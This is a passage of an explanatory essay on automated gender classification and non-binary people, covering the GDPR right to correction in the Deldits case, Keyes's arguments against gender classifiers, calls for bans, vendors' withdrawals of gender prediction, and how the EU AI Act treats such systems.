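In Europe, people can sometimes insist on a correction even if the software has no option for it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. In *Deldits*, decided in March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to gender. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian trans man but registered him as female, and refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that an authority must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity, and that it may ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery.

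*Deldits* helps trans men and women more clearly than it helps non-binary people. The case concerned a man who wanted a public register to list him as "male", an entry it already offered. It did not establish that a register or a company's database must add a third value for someone like Robin. Accuracy also depends on why an organisation holds the data. A company might argue that its field records perceived gender, so "female" could be accurate about Robin.

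### The case for not inferring gender

Keyes goes further than any of these proposals and argues that developers should not build or use gender classifiers at all. The main argument has three steps:

1. A gender classifier assigns a gender to people from the outside, without asking them.
2. The existence of trans people shows that self-knowledge, not outside assignment, determines gender.
3. A program that assigns gender from the outside therefore contradicts what it means to be trans, however many trans people are in its training data.

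Keyes concludes that a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms". On this argument, a third label would not help, because the program would still decide who gets it. The feedback system would help only partly, because it lets the user decide the final label but still makes the first guess without being told.

The argument depends on what the label is meant to describe. Someone who believes that sex determines gender will reject the second step. A researcher who labels perceived gender can accept that step and reply that the label doesn't define anyone's gender, just as a survey of first impressions doesn't. This reply works for a study of how editors treat authors with feminine names, but it is weaker when a company uses the label to greet, sort or admit people, because the company is then treating the label as true of them.

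Keyes also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on any theory of gender. Researchers have proposed using classifiers to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet. The operator might check the person's documents, tell them to leave or call the police. Trans people already face harassment and violence in such encounters. An architect who chose this system would also have a reason to divide every toilet into male and female, since the software needs two groups. Non-binary people could then be shut out of every toilet in the building.

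Keyes also argues that errors which fall mainly on one group are discrimination, even if someone might call them an acceptable error rate because trans people are a small part of the population. Keyes adds that trans people are already treated as an exception almost everywhere else.

#### The campaign for a ban

In 2021 the campaign group All Out and its partners asked the European Commission to ban software that infers gender or sexual orientation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the EU's two data protection bodies called that year for a general ban on automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait and voices, in publicly accessible spaces. In their joint opinion, they also recommended banning the use of biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour) to sort people by gender.

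Quaresmini and Zanotti agree that a complete ban would presumably protect people, but doubt that it is feasible, given the commercial interest in these tools. Enforcement would certainly be incomplete, because anyone can run an open-source gender classifier on their own computer, and an inspector would have trouble finding a label that a company stores without showing it to anyone. But commercial vendors advertise their gender fields in public documentation, so a regulator could easily find those vendors. A ban could therefore greatly reduce the use of classifiers in shops and apps, even if it didn't stop every hobbyist.

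A different objection is that a ban would make bias harder to detect. To check whether a face recognition system fails more often on women, an auditor has to know which people in the test are women. In a test with a few thousand volunteers, the auditor can ask them, as Sony AI did when it collected pronouns for its FHIBE images. Researchers studying the LAION collection couldn't ask the people in 400 million web images, so they used a classifier to label gender.

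This is a good reason to exempt research on large datasets from a ban, but not to let a shop classify its customers. It also offers little to non-binary people, because an audit that uses a two-label classifier counts them as women or men and so can't show whether the system being tested fails on them.

### What companies withdrew and what they still sell

Some large vendors stopped predicting gender even though no law required it. In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people in images with words such as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because a person's gender can't be inferred from their appearance. Google's service had no gender field in the 2019 audit, so the change affected its descriptive labels. The label "person" is correct for Robin, unlike "woman".

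IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. It cited concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling, so non-binary people benefited from a decision made mainly for other reasons.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the parts of its Face service that inferred gender, age, emotion and details such as hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until June 2023. The company said such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept an exception for accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

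Sighted people can see how a stranger presents themselves, and blind people may want the same information, which they could lose if a system stops labeling gender. A description of the stranger's hair and clothes would provide much of it without a gender label, though listeners might still infer a gender.

Two of the four gender classifiers that the 2019 audit tested for accuracy, IBM's and Microsoft's, are therefore no longer on general sale. Amazon still sells its two-label prediction, but advises customers not to use it for decisions about people's rights or access, which is close to the condition that Quaresmini and Zanotti propose. The advice doesn't change the output, so a customer who ignores it will still get "female" for Robin. Realeyes and the open-source library UniFace also still offer only two labels.

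Withdrawals by individual companies also matter less now that general-purpose models can describe pictures. A developer who can't find a gender field can prompt a vision-language model to label someone male or female, and the experiment with faceless figures at work suggests that the model will do so.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some systems that sort people by their biometric data, but not gender classifiers. The text of the ban, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It doesn't list sex, gender or gender identity. All Out's campaign had asked for bans on inferring gender and sexual orientation, but only the second became law.

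Gender classifiers still fall within the Act's general definition of biometric categorisation. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 16* gives sex as its first example of a category. The lawmakers therefore knew that software sorts people by sex but left the practice out of the ban.

The Act's list of bans also leaves out programs that claim to detect non-binary people from their faces. This gap is striking because such a program could expose people in much the same way as one that claims to detect gay people, which the Act bans.

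Even for the listed characteristics, the ban applies only when a system sorts individuals, not when it analyses a group without singling anyone out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It doesn't cover a feature that another service strictly needs for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their face. Sorting people by their clothes or social media activity doesn't count as biometric categorisation. These rules would therefore not cover tools that guess gender from names, or Twitter's guesses from the links people clicked, even if the list included gender.

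The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. *Recital 30* gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Future of Privacy Forum explains that developers may need such labels to check that their training data represent different groups, and that the Act may sometimes require this. A law can thus ban a kind of inference and still allow bias audits. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that amendments now in force extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make audits easier, but auditors could still leave out non-binary people.

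#### Whether gender classifiers are "high-risk"

The Act permits "high-risk" systems only under stricter conditions, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* lists biometric categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" among these systems. It is unclear whether this includes gender. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law, so a plain reading of "protected attributes" would include it.

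The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) point to a narrower reading. According to Future of Privacy Forum's summary, they describe systems as high-risk if they infer data that Article 9 of the GDPR specially protects. That article lists ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, among others, but not sex or gender. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could take the broader view.

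The question has also become less urgent for vendors because the amendments postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to biometrics. If the rules do cover gender classifiers, vendors will need test data that represent the people on whom customers use the product. That could oblige them to document how their classifiers treat non-binary people, which hardly any vendor does today.

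Whether or not a gender classifier is high-risk, Article 50 of the Act requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement uses. A restaurant in the EU that installed an advertising screen like the one in the Norwegian pizzeria would have to tell diners that it was classifying them by gender, rather than leave them to find out when it crashed. Robin could then decide whether to walk past the screen, but the Act would not entitle them to a label other than "male" or "female".
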